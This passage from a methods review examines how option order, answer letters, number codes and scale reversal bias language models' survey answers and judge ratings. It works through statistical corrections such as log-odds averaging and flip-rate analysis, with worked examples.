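| Llama 2 13B | +45.8 | −0.66 |
| Llama 2 70B | +5.1 | −0.14 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | −9.8 | −0.32 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | −9.3 | −0.32 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | −0.5 (not significant) | +0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7 (not significant) | +0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | −11.1 | +0.28 |

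The table omits Solar because Tjuatja and colleagues first reported its shift as −9.7 and later as +9.7. Their printed formula for the order effect is also unclear, so the directions of the other shifts are taken from their classification.

The three base models' answers shifted in the same direction as people's, while those of three models with further training shifted the opposite way. But the base models' resemblance to people may be superficial. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such models have a strong bias towards answering A, which would also favour the top of the list without the satisficing that Krosnick and Alwin describe. The size of the effect suggests the same for the two smaller models, whose answers shifted by 24.9 and 45.8 percentage points, whereas reversing the card of children's qualities moved people's choices by at most 17. The comparison is rough, because Tjuatja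 and colleagues did not put their altered questions to people and relied on the direction of effects in earlier studies.

Other evidence also counts against a general resemblance. Rupprecht and colleagues found that models favoured the last option on World Values Survey questions, the opposite of the usual human tendency with written lists. Models that match human opinions well also do not necessarily react to order as people do. The two GPT-3.5 models matched Pew's respondents almost equally well on the original questions, yet they reacted very differently to the changes. These results show that human-like order effects cannot be assumed, but Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are old models, so the results do not show how current models behave.

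Confident people are less affected by changes to a question, so if order effects measure the strength of a preference, a model's answers should shift more on questions where it is less certain. The last column of the table shows this pattern for Llama 2 70B Chat and the two GPT-3.5 models. The other five models' answers shifted more on questions where the model had seemed more certain.

A-bias could also explain this. A model that almost always answers A has very low entropy and looks sure of its opinion, but its recorded opinion changes completely when the researcher reverses the list. Certainty under one ordering is therefore a poor measure of how strong a preference is, and researchers have to compare answers across orderings to measure that strength.

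## Does the model follow an option's position, its letter or its number?

A balanced design can cancel an order effect without showing what caused it. The cause matters when a researcher changes the labels, adds sample answers to the prompt or replaces letters with numbers, because a correction that worked for one cue may fail for another.

### Moving the letters and the lines separately

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated the effects of letter and position in an appendix to their census study, using five older families of open models: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, MPT, Pythia and LLaMA. They randomised both the line and the letter of each option, so "Male" could appear on either line with either letter. They collected 3,000 responses for each model and question, then calculated how often the model chose each line and how often it chose each letter.

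Suppose a model with two options picks A 80 percent of the time when A is on the top line and 60 percent when A is on the bottom line. Averaged over both arrangements, it picks A 70 percent of the time, 20 points more than an unbiased model would. It picks the top line 80 percent of the time when A is there and 40 percent when B is there, which averages 60 percent, or 10 points too many. A researcher who always prints A on top would see only the 80 percent and report a 30-point bias toward A, which is the sum of the letter bias and the position bias.

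The pulls can also cancel. A model that picks A 50 percent of the time when A is on the top line and 90 percent when A is on the bottom line has pulls of 0.20 towards A and 0.20 towards the bottom. Its A-bias would be zero if A were always on the top line, as it usually is.

The researchers used chi-squared tests to check whether each model's choices departed from an even spread. On most questions, the models were significantly biased towards some letters and towards some positions. Letter bias was more common. Both biases became less common in larger models, but position bias declined faster, and letter bias remained very common at every size.

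With 3,000 responses, these tests had at least a 98 percent chance of detecting a bias as small as the equivalent of a 55 to 45 split on a two-option question. The number of significant results therefore shows how widespread the biases were, but is a poor measure of their size. The pull towards A was usually stronger than the pull towards the first line, especially in the smaller models. This is another reason to doubt that such models resemble people who favour the top of a printed list, because the preference for A persisted when A was not on the first line.

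### Why A, and what happens without it

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that models favour A because it is a common first word in English sentences. To test this, they replaced the letter B with I, which is an even more common first word. The small models then preferred I to A. Alphabetical order can't explain this, since A still comes before I.

The result may depend partly on first-token readout. After "Answer:", a model might give "I" a high probability because it is about to write "I think", and the readout would count that as choosing option I. The same can happen with the letter A, because one of the answers to the question about made-up news is "A lot". If that answer is beside D and the model starts to write it out, the first token may be "A", and the researcher would record whichever answer is beside A. Reordering the options balances this error across the other answers,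 but it doesn't recover the answer the model was going to give.

In a second follow-up, the researchers used letters that are about equally frequent in written English, starting with R, S, N and L. The share of questions with significant letter bias fell somewhat, but position bias became much more common, in models of every size. It seems that when no letter stands out, the models rely more on the line. A researcher who switched to these letters and checked only for letter bias would see an improvement and might wrongly stop reordering the options. (PriDe's estimate of a model's label preferences would also need to be redone after such a switch.)

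### Questions with nothing to know

Newer models also use letters as cues, but not all in the same way. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) tested 13 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions, each with four options. The questions and options are made of random words. The researchers marked one option per question as correct at random, so the expected score is 25 percent.

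The prompt began with five solved examples. In the main test, the researchers moved the correct option to the same place in the examples and in the question that followed, so if the examples all had the answer C, the question did too. Every model averaged at least 40 percent, and some scored above 95. When the correct options stayed in their original random places, all the models scored about 25 percent. The high scores therefore came from the pattern in the examples rather than from a fixed preference for one letter.

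GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, referred to the examples' answers in its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B never mentioned them but consistently scored above 50 percent. Gemma 3 27B used the pattern less reliably, with a median score of around 50 percent.

In this test the letter C was always on the third line, so the scores alone don't show whether a model had copied the letter or the position. Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with dashes and asked for the full text of the chosen option. The correct option stayed on the same line in the examples and the question, so a model that had learned to pick the third line could still have scored 100 percent. Eight of the 13 models fell to an average of about 25 percent, which suggests that they had mostly been copying letters. Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B stayed well above 25 percent in every arrangement, so they probably used position as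 well.

The form of the reply mattered more than the labels in the list. Six models averaged close to chance when the options were labelled with letters but the replies were in full text. Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B still scored well above chance when the options had dashes and the replies were letters. They could repeat the letter from the examples without using the list.

Many surveys of models include no solved examples, but some prompts contain something similar. One alternative prompt in the census study shows a sample question with the answer C, and another includes earlier questions and the model's answers. With the second prompt, a model that happened to answer A three times in a row might continue with A. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these prompts made little difference, though they tested older models and did not build a pattern into the answers.

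Such copying can also make a model look stable. In NonsenseQA, whenever the researchers moved an option's content, they also moved the answers in the examples. A model that always repeated the letter from the examples therefore chose the same content every time, and its flip rate over those arrangements would be zero.

### One item under two number codes

Numbers raise a further problem because they have sizes as well as places in a list. A five-point agreement scale can run from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", or the other way round. To compare the two versions, the researcher subtracts each answer in the second version from 6, so that 5 always means "strongly agree". The general rule is to add the lowest and highest numbers on the scale and subtract the answer. For a scale from 0 to 3 this gives 3 minus the answer, and for a scale from −5 to +5 it changes the answer's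 sign.

The table shows how three hypothetical models would answer the statement "I enjoy meeting new people".

| Model | Answer when 5 = strongly agree | Answer when 1 = strongly agree | Second answer after recoding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the statement | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Always answers 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Always answers 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A model that always answers 4 seems to agree with the statement when 5 means "strongly agree" and to disagree when 1 does. Once the answers are recoded to the same direction, its average is 3, the same as a neutral model's. Reversing the scale exposes this habit only if the researcher looks at the two directions separately, and it can't expose a habit of always answering 3.

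Averaging scores from both directions of the scale gives the right answer if a preference for higher numbers shifts the model's average score equally in each direction, but may not if it replaces some of the model's answers. Suppose the content of a statement would lead a model to answer 3.6 on average, but the model also leans half a point towards higher numbers. It scores 4.1 in one direction and, after recoding, 3.1 in the other, which average to 3.6. Now suppose a model strongly agrees with a statement but answers 4 half the time regardless of content. It averages 4.5 when 5 means "strongly agree". When 1 does, it averages 2.5, or 3.5 after recoding. The overall average is 4, although the answers that depended on content were all equivalent to 5. Reversing the scale has removed the preference for higher numbers but has moved the score towards the middle.

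In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) use the first kind of habit to justify averaging. They argue that a bias on a one-dimensional scale can only raise or lower the answer, so inverting the scale and averaging should remove it. They asked 15 models to rate nine statements about utilitarian ethics from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" under six versions of the instructions. Some versions used the numbers 1 to 7 and others used only words, and both kinds appeared in both directions.

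They also discarded 5 of their 30 measurements because the answers varied too much. This helps catch models that follow numbers. A model that always answered 7 would score 7 in one direction and 1 in the other, giving a standard deviation of 3, the largest possible. Falcon 40B came close, with 2.76 on one group of statements and 2.57 on the other. But a model that always answered 4, the midpoint, would have a standard deviation of zero and be kept as consistently neutral.

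The problem is milder for studies that compare ratings. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, had 11 models rate descriptions of people, such as applicants for a flat, and estimated how the rating changed with gender, religion and other attributes. They ran every scale in both directions, keeping the numbers in place and reversing the words. If a model leans towards high numbers by a constant amount, all ratings rise equally, so the differences between them would stay the same even without reversal.

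However, a model that often gives the same number whatever the description says would show smaller differences, and reversal would not restore them. In the housing experiment, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B showed almost no effect of any attribute. They may have treated the applicants alike, or they may have largely ignored the descriptions. Weeber and colleagues pooled the results from the two directions, but separate results could help distinguish between these explanations.

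### Reversed personality scales and missing recodes

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) made an early attempt to measure the effect of reversal. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, they gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 chat models 300 personality statements, 60 for each of the five main traits. One prompt had lettered options, one had numbered options, and one had no list and asked for a number from 1 to 5 "with 1 being agree and 5 being disagree". They then reversed each prompt.

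Three prompts and five traits give 15 comparisons per model. Reversal significantly changed the scores in 8 of them for Llama 2 70B, 11 for the 13B model and 13 for the 7B model. For ChatGPT, they found significant differences in 29 of 30 comparisons, half of which were between different prompts, so reversal must account for at least 14. (Their description of the tests lists pairs of reversed prompts, but the scores they print fit a comparison of each prompt with its own reversal better.)

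Under the prompt without a list, ChatGPT's openness score was 2.57 when 1 meant "agree" and 3.60 when 5 did. This difference could mean that the model follows numbers, but that depends on whether the researchers recoded the first score, which they don't say.

If they did, ChatGPT's original answers averaged 6 − 2.57 = 3.43, almost the same as the 3.60 it gave when the meanings were swapped, so the model would have ignored the mapping. If they didn't, 2.57 on a scale where 1 means "agree" is mild agreement. That is equivalent to 3.43 on the other scale, where the model gave 3.60, so it would have expressed nearly the same view both times. The other four traits have the same ambiguity, because each pair of scores adds up to about 6. One of the most striking differences in the study could therefore support either conclusion.

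*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) corrects an earlier audit of models as substitutes for survey respondents. The scale was not reversed, but 13 of the 68 statements were worded so that agreement expressed a negative attitude. The human data already had the answers to these items reversed, but the researchers forgot to recode the models' answers. Reversing the models' answers removed the divergence on the 13 items, restored the sign of their correlations with the other 55, and changed the ranking of the models.

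The original audit also had a faulty index of how readily models agree with items regardless of content. It subtracted the average answer on the reversed items from the average on the others, so it was highest for the models that followed the content most closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model that follows the content perfectly might score 1 on the ordinary items and 0 on the reversed ones, giving an index of 1. A model that agrees with everything would score 1 on both, giving an index of 0. The corrected index averages the two means and subtracts 0.5, which gives 0 for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

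### A depression questionnaire in reverse

In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) found that reversing the scale of the Beck Depression Inventory changed the apparent diagnosis. The inventory has 21 questions with four statements each, numbered from 0 for the healthiest to 3 for the most depressed. In the reversed version, "I do not feel sad" was numbered 3 instead of 0, and the researchers subtracted each answer's number from 3 to recode it. The models answered each version as 250 simulated people, identified only by a title and a surname.

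With the standard numbering, Qwen 2.5 72B scored in the normal range, GPT-4o mini in the range for a mild mood disturbance, and Llama 3.1 70B in the range for moderate depression. With the reversed numbering, the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama fell significantly, into lower severity ranges, while Qwen's rose slightly.

A bias towards high numbers would explain the two falls, because it raises the depression score in the standard version and lowers it in the reversed one. Even a small bias matters when the total adds up 21 answers. A quarter of a point per question would raise one total by 5.25 points and lower the other by the same amount, a gap of 10.5 on a scale from 0 to 63. The cause could equally be a bias towards the last statement. Reversing the statements can't separate the two explanations, because the numbers ran from 0 to 3 in both versions and the last statement therefore always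 had the highest number.

### When an average should not count

Averaging the two directions can also make a model that ignores the questions look human. This can easily happen with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has six items on each of five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). Answers run from 1 to 6, so each concern has a score between 6 and 36. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave a Norwegian version to six open models and compared them with 1,282 Norwegians.

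A model that always answered 4 would score 24 on every concern. With the scale reversed, each 4 becomes 7 − 4 = 3 and the score is 18. The average of the two scores is 21, which is within about a point of the Norwegian averages for loyalty (21.6), authority (22.0) and purity (20.0). The model would be far from the human average only on care and fairness, where Norwegians averaged about 27.

One of the models, NorMistral 7B, almost always answered 1 unless the prompt ended with "Svar:" (Norwegian for "Answer:").

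Andersen and Dichas therefore added an attention check with two control items, of which an attentive person should rate one low and the other high. A model passed if its probability of answering both on the correct half of the scale was at least 92.2 percent, the pass rate among the Norwegian respondents. In the runs with one item per prompt, any threshold between 37.2 and 93.8 percent would have given the same result, because no model scored in that range.

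Three models failed with the usual scale. The table shows how far the other three are from the Norwegian average, using a squared distance that gives less weight to differences in directions where people vary more.

| Model | Attention check, usual scale | Attention check, reversed scale | Distance, usual scale | Distance, reversed scale | Distance of the averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
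| Gemma 4 E4B | Passed | Passed | 5.42 | 2.80 | 3.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | Passed | Passed | 8.98 | 4.42 | 6.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | Passed (99%) | Failed (30%) | 11.59 | Not used | Not used |

Qwen3-8B would have passed as an attentive respondent in a study that used only one scale direction. But it failed on the reversed scale, which suggests it followed the digits, or their places in the list, more than the words beside them. Andersen and Dichas averaged the two directions only for the models that passed both checks. They say the average may be no closer to a model's real profile than either result alone, but that it avoids an arbitrary choice of direction.

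A model can pass the check and still be affected by the numbers. For both models that passed twice, reversing the scale cut the distance from Norwegians by about half. Because the researchers averaged the scores before measuring the distance, the three distances in each row also show how far apart a model's two profiles were. Gemma 4's were about 1.8 apart on the same squared measure, half the distance between its averaged profile and the Norwegian one.

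### Range, sign and format

Reversal changes which words go with which numbers but keeps the same set of numbers. In October 2026, Jo and colleagues tested what happens when the numbers themselves change, using five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The models scored 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity. This task differs from an attitude survey because the models judged a text rather than reporting an opinion of their own.

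Each text received scores on 16 scales, which had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. Some scales allowed decimals, while others allowed only whole numbers, and some included negative numbers. The researchers converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and divided that range into three equal categories. They then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one respect.

| What changed | Average change in a text's score | Texts that changed category |
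|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers or decimals | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Negative numbers or none | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Some of this comes from rounding. A text whose score should be 0.25 must get 0 or 0.5 on a three-point scale of whole numbers. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding to three points would move them by 0.125 on average, and the measured difference between whole numbers and decimals on three-point scales was 0.146. On 21-point scales, rounding would account for only about 0.01 of the measured 0.078. The models also ran with sampling, so their scores would probably have varied somewhat even on an unchanged scale.

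Negative numbers are a clearer case, because adding them doesn't change how finely a scale divides the range. They had the largest effect on toxicity scores. Depending on what the researchers changed, 29 to 40 percent of the comments moved to a different category, compared with 13 to 15 percent of the texts for political leaning and 8 to 10 percent for sentiment. The models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic" even on scales where it was the midpoint. A harmless comment that scores 0 is at the bottom of a scale from 0 to 10 but in the middle of one from −5 to +5. A mildly toxic comment that scores 2 falls in the lowest category on the first scale and the highest on the second.

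Negative numbers may have suited political leaning and sentiment better because those qualities have two opposite ends, whereas toxicity runs from none to a lot. The shift for toxicity is in the same direction as the one Schwarz and colleagues found in people, who chose the lower half of a scale less often when its numbers were negative. But toxicity was the only one-ended quality tested, so something else about that task could explain the difference.

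Detailed scoring instructions barely changed these effects, and more reasoning reduced them only slightly in the three open models. The choice of model mattered much less than the choice of task. Researchers therefore can't count on a better prompt or another model to make different scales comparable.

### What each result requires of a design

Researchers need to shuffle the letters separately to find the cause of a simple bias, but not to cancel it. Using unusual letters is no substitute for rotation, because position bias can replace letter bias. With first-token readout, it also helps to avoid labels that could be the first word of a reply, particularly when one of the answers starts with that word.

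The answers in solved examples should also cover all the letters and positions equally, and they should not move when the question's options are reordered. Asking each question in a new conversation prevents a model from copying the letters it chose earlier.

For rating scales, presenting the scale in two directions is enough to cancel a steady lean towards higher numbers or towards one end of the list, but telling these leans apart takes four versions. The table gives the results for a hypothetical model whose answers would average 3.6 on content alone, with a lean of 0.5 towards higher numbers and 0.2 towards the top of the list.

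| Top line | Bottom line | Agreement after recoding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 = Strongly agree | 1 = Strongly disagree | 4.3 |
| 1 = Strongly disagree | 5 = Strongly agree | 3.9 |
| 1 = Strongly agree | 5 = Strongly disagree | 3.3 |
| 5 = Strongly disagree | 1 = Strongly agree | 2.9 |

The first two rows average 4.1 and the last two 3.1, so the pull of the numbers is half the difference, 0.5. The rows with "strongly agree" on top average 3.8 and the other two 3.4, so the pull of the top line is 0.2. Most reversal studies use only the two middle rows. Those rows average 3.6, the same as all four, but half the difference between them is only 0.3. This understates the pull of the numbers because the pull of the top line is subtracted from it.

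Researchers should publish the recoding rule and the average for each direction. Qwen3-8B's results show that a check that the model reads the words has to work in both directions. The check also needs items that call for answers at opposite ends of the scale, because otherwise it would miss a habit of choosing the midpoint. When comparing a model with people, researchers should keep the range and sign of the scale the people saw, and reverse the words without introducing new numbers.

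## Does an average over orderings measure a preference?

In a balanced design, each answer option appears beside the letter A equally often, so a model that always answers A has an exactly uniform adjusted response. A model with no preference, which gives each of four letters a probability of 0.25 every time, has the same adjusted response. A researcher has to look at the answers under each ordering to tell the two models apart.

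| Model | Probabilities of A, B, C and D under every ordering | Adjusted response | Average entropy under one ordering | Entropy of the adjusted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 for each content | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| No preference | 0.25 each | 0.25 for each content | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The difference between the last two columns is 2 bits for the model that always answers A and zero for the other model. It is zero whenever a model gives the same distribution over option contents under every ordering, and it grows as the ordering determines more of the answer. Either explanation could account for the near-uniform census answers of base models, though the strong A-bias of the smaller ones suggests that they choose by letter.

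If a model returns only text, one answer per ordering is not enough to tell whether it always answers A or has no preference. A model without a preference might pick at random, so in both cases the chosen option would change when the options move. Asking each ordering several times distinguishes the two, because only the random model's answers would vary within an ordering.

A model that answers "A" under every ordering may still prefer one of the options, because it could have one of the fragile preferences that Yin and colleagues describe.

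The way researchers count answers in pairwise-choice studies can also produce a 50–50 result. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) has models compare outcomes in both orders and counts an unreadable answer as half a vote for each option. A model that refused every comparison would therefore get the same 50–50 result as one that always answered A. Readers can rule this out only if the researchers publish the number of unreadable answers.

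Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, faced the same ambiguity with shopping assistants. They measured the effect of a sales line, such as a claim that a product is a best-seller, by raising the product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. Each product came first equally often, so a model that always recommended the first product would choose the advertised one half the time at every price, and the measured value of every sales line would be zero. They left Llama 3.1 8B out of their comparisons between models because position drove its choices. They treat a balanced share as a description of what a model does when its options come in random order, not as a preference free of position.

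Unequal order effects can also create a difference between two averages. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines data on whether language models favour text by the same model. Position decided 72 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's choices about its own product descriptions, but only 26 percent of its choices about other models' descriptions. Across all answers, its own descriptions won 63 percent of the time, and it seemed to favour them 19.5 percentage points less than the others. Among the items where it made the same choice in both orders, its own descriptions won 83 percent of the time, and it favoured them 1.9 points more than the others.

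The 83 percent is not the true figure either, because it leaves out the close decisions, where position had the most influence. But the comparison shows that most of the apparent dislike came from ties. Across all four sets of results, position determined about the same share of choices for a model's own text as for other text (42 and 41 percent), and leaving those choices out hardly changed the average gap.

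### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

When a model prefers one option but is strongly biased towards whichever option is listed first, the plain average over orderings understates the preference. The arithmetic is easiest with the log-odds of a probability p, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 when p is one half, positive when p is higher and negative when it is lower.

Suppose a model prefers X to Y by 1 in log-odds, and whichever option comes first gains 3. With X first, the log-odds of choosing X are 1 + 3 = 4, a probability of 0.98. With Y first, they are 1 − 3 = −2, a probability of 0.12. The two probabilities average 0.55, but without the order effect the model would choose X with a probability of 0.73.

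Averaging the log-odds instead gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, the original preference. Half the difference between the two log-odds, (4 + 2)/2 = 3, is the bonus. The table shows the same preference with bonuses of different sizes.

| First-place bonus | Chooses X when X is first | Chooses X when X is second | Average probability | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |
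| 2 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 1 |

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that this holds in general for two options with a constant bonus. The average probability is above one half exactly when the model prefers X, but any nonzero bonus moves it closer to one half than the preference alone would put it. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) also averages log-odds over the two orders, to score competing language models.

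Two models' averages may differ because their order effects differ. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of first names, showing each pair in both orders. Names that begin with a vowel won 74 to 76 percent of their comparisons with other names for four of the models, but 60 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku also chose the name listed first 82 percent of the time, compared with 51 to 57 percent for the other models. Its preference for initial vowels may be weaker, but an equally strong preference combined with a stronger bias towards the first option would produce the same pattern.

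Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, measured the shrinkage in models that judge which of two responses is better. (Another Liu led the work on *Stance Drift*.) They call a judge's sensitivity the amount by which its log-odds change when the difference in quality grows by one unit. For responses of nearly equal quality, averaging over both orders multiplies this sensitivity by about

1 − D²,

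where D is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good responses than the second. A judge that picks the first one 90 percent of the time has a D of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so its sensitivity appears to be only 36 percent of its real value. In the example with a bonus of 3, D is 0.905 and the formula gives 0.18. The average probability of 0.55 has log-odds of 0.20, where the actual preference is 1.

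To test the formula, they estimated each judge's position effect on 594 prompts and fitted its sensitivity on 198 others, with and without a correction for position. Among the 15 judges for which they could calculate a ratio, the loss of sensitivity without the correction closely followed 1 − D². Averaging both orders still left Llama 4 Scout's sensitivity at 54 percent of the corrected value and Gemma 3n E4B's at 71 percent. Correcting for position also changed the top model on one leaderboard from claude-v1 to GPT-4, which was the human voters' choice.

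Such a correction works only if the preference has some effect on the model's answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first response in more than 99 percent of its judgments on swapped pairs, and its sensitivity was zero even after the correction.

The shrinkage also distorts the distances between options. Suppose three outcomes have values of 2, 1 and 0 in log-odds, and the first-place bonus is 3. When two outcomes are one unit apart, the probability of choosing the better one, averaged over both orders, is 0.55, or 0.20 in log-odds. When they are two units apart, it is 0.63, or 0.54 in log-odds. Two steps of 0.20 do not add up to 0.54, so no set of values fits all three averages. Cai and colleagues prove that such a misfit is usual, though it is slight when the bonus is small.

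Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to choices averaged over both orders. A strong tendency to answer A would not change which of two outcomes ranks higher, but it would shrink the distance between their utilities, and short distances would shrink proportionally more than long ones. The paper's exchange rates between lives in different countries depend on those distances, so this tendency could distort them.

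With more than two options, the equivalent method is to average the logarithm of each content's probability over the rotations and then rescale. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026), which describes a way to get a probability for each option from an ordinary language model, gives a short proof for a cyclic design. Suppose each option's score is the sum of a term for its content and a bonus for its position. Over all the rotations, every content receives every bonus once, so the bonuses add the same amount to each total and cancel in the rescaling.

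In the earlier cyclic-design example, averaging the logarithms recovers the content terms exactly. The plain average comes close only because the letter bias is mild.

Which average to use depends on the purpose. Averaging the log-odds estimates what a model would choose if position had no effect, while averaging the probabilities predicts how often it will choose each option when the order is random. If a polling organisation randomised the order for its respondents, their pooled answers are an average of choices over orders, so the natural comparison is with the plain average of the model's probabilities.

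### What two orders can't show

In the two-option example, the researcher uses two measurements, 0.98 and 0.12, to work out two unknowns, the preference and the bonus. Some pair of values will always fit exactly, so the fit can't test the assumption that the bonus simply adds to the preference.

The same two numbers could also come from a model that picks the first option regardless of content 86 percent of the time and chooses by content the rest of the time. To match 0.98 and 0.12, it would have to choose X in 87 percent of the cases where it chose by content. The same data therefore give a preference of 0.55, 0.73 or 0.87, all in favour of X, depending on what the researcher means by preference and how the order effect works.

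With three options, the additive assumption can be tested. Each ordering gives two independent log-odds, so the three orderings of a cyclic design give six. The additive account has four unknowns, two for the contents and two for the positions. If no choice of these four fits the six measurements closely, the bonus depends on something besides position, such as an option's neighbours.

Comparing many questions tests the stronger assumption that the bonus is the same for all of them. Yin and colleagues' results count against this, because their models favoured the first of two good options but the second of two poor ones. Averaging the log-odds separately for each question avoids the problem, since the bonus can then differ between questions. But even one question's bonus may not be stable. In the data on model-written text, GPT-3.5 judged the same set of film summaries twice on one day, and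 chose the first text 11 percent of the time in one run and 49 percent in the other.

Log-odds are also hard to estimate from text answers. If an interface returns only a letter, the researcher has to estimate each probability by repeating the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues collected ten answers per order. With a true probability of 0.98, all ten answers would be X about 83 percent of the time, and the estimated log-odds would then be infinite. A common fix is to add half an answer to each option's count, which gives log-odds of 3.0 for ten out of ten. The true value is 4, so the estimate depends heavily on the fix. Plain averages of the counts don't need one.

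Cai and colleagues and the OSCAR team both avoid infinite estimates by fitting all of a judge's comparisons together, with one position effect per judge. This uses the data more efficiently but assumes that the effect is the same for every pair. For a survey with text answers, the safest course is to report the choice shares in each order, use their average to infer the direction of a preference, and make no claim about its strength when the two orders disagree.

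### How flips and label preferences combine

Many studies measure order effects by calculating each letter's share of a model's answers over a whole set of questions. In October 2026, Ok and colleagues proved that the spread of these shares in a balanced design equals the flip rate times the positional skew. The derivation takes a few steps.

If the chosen content of a question never changes, each letter gets a share of exactly 1/K of its answers. If F is the flip rate and g(r) is the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter r, the share of all answers on that letter is

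f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(r).

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = F × [g(r) − 1/K].

Every letter's deviation from an even share is therefore F times the deviation among the flipping questions. The standard deviation over the letters shrinks by the same factor, so

SD(f) = F × SD(g),

and SD(g) is the positional skew. The same step gives the A-bias, if the researcher counts chosen letters, as F × [g(A) − 1/K].

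Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions under a cyclic design, which asks each question in four orderings. On 40 flipping questions it always answers A, and on the other 60 it always picks the same option, whatever its letter. The 60 stable questions give 60 answers to each letter, and the 40 flipping questions add 160 answers to A. Of the 400 answers, 55 percent are A and 15 percent are each of the other letters, so the standard deviation of the four letter shares is 0.173. The standard deviation for the flipping questions alone is 0.433, and multiplying it by their 0.40 share of the questions gives the overall 0.173.

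A model that flips twice as often can have exactly the same letter shares:

| Flipping questions | Shares of their answers on A, B, C and D | Flip rate | Skew | Spread of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.40 | 0.433 | 0.173 |
| 80 of 100 | 62.5%, 12.5%, 12.5%, 12.5% | 0.80 | 0.217 | 0.173 |

The model in the top row gives a consistent answer to 60 questions and the one in the bottom row to only 20, but a researcher who looked only at how often each model answered A would rate them equal. The spread can be zero even when every answer flips, for example if a model answers A under every ordering on a quarter of the questions, B on another quarter, and likewise C and D on the rest. Even use of the letters is therefore no evidence that a model's answers depend on the content of the options.

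The proof needs a balanced design. If researchers show a five-point scale in its usual order and in reverse, a model that always picks the neutral option for its content answers C every time. No question flips, but the letters are as uneven as possible. Ok and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the unevenness that the stable questions contribute, using only the list of orderings and the model's choices. With four random orderings shared by all questions, the uncorrected formula was off by about 18 percent for a typical model and test.

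### What the corrections change, and where answers flip

In experiments by Ok and colleagues, PriDe mainly reduced the skew. They also tried multiplying the probabilities that each option's content received under an ordering and its reverse, which is the same as averaging their logarithms, and this mainly reduced the flips. The table gives their figures for the knowledge tests with at least three options.

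| Effect | PriDe | Multiplying an ordering and its reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that stopped flipping | 3.5% | 15.9% |
| Questions that started flipping | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Typical change in skew | −32% | −24% |

When the researchers divided the probabilities by PriDe's estimated letter preferences but assigned those estimates to the wrong letters, the skew rose. PriDe's effect therefore depends on matching the model's own letter preferences rather than on merely disturbing the probabilities.

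Because reversal swaps A with D, the multiplication turns a preference for A alone into a weaker one for both A and D.

The questions that flipped were mostly those whose two most likely options were close. In a random pair of one flipping question and one stable question, the flipping one had the smaller gap between its two most likely options about 85 percent of the time. Among questions that a model got wrong under every ordering, the flipping one still had the smaller gap 76 percent of the time, so the pattern is not just due to hard questions being both uncertain and unstable.

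*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) supports this with a measure that doesn't depend on order. The researchers had models assess each option separately and picked out three leading candidates. When a model's answer flipped on a question with 20 options, at least one of the two answers was among those three more than 90 percent of the time. These findings fit Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) that order matters when a model is unsure between its top choices and also has a positional bias.

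The flip rate, the skew and the proof that connects them don't require correct answers, so they also apply to surveys. A researcher can report the flip rate and the skew from the same answers that go into the average. The gap between the two leading options can mislead under a single ordering, because a strong bias towards answering A can look like a firm opinion. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the gap after averaging or by assessing each option separately.

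The benefit of making answers stable is harder to judge in a survey. Of the knowledge-test questions whose answers stopped flipping after the multiplication, about two in five settled on a wrong answer. In nine out of ten of those cases, the wrong answer was the one the model had already given most often across the orderings. In a survey, the same method would tend to turn the most frequent answer into the only one. The result would be more consistent, but nobody could check whether the model holds the view more firmly than its original answers suggested.

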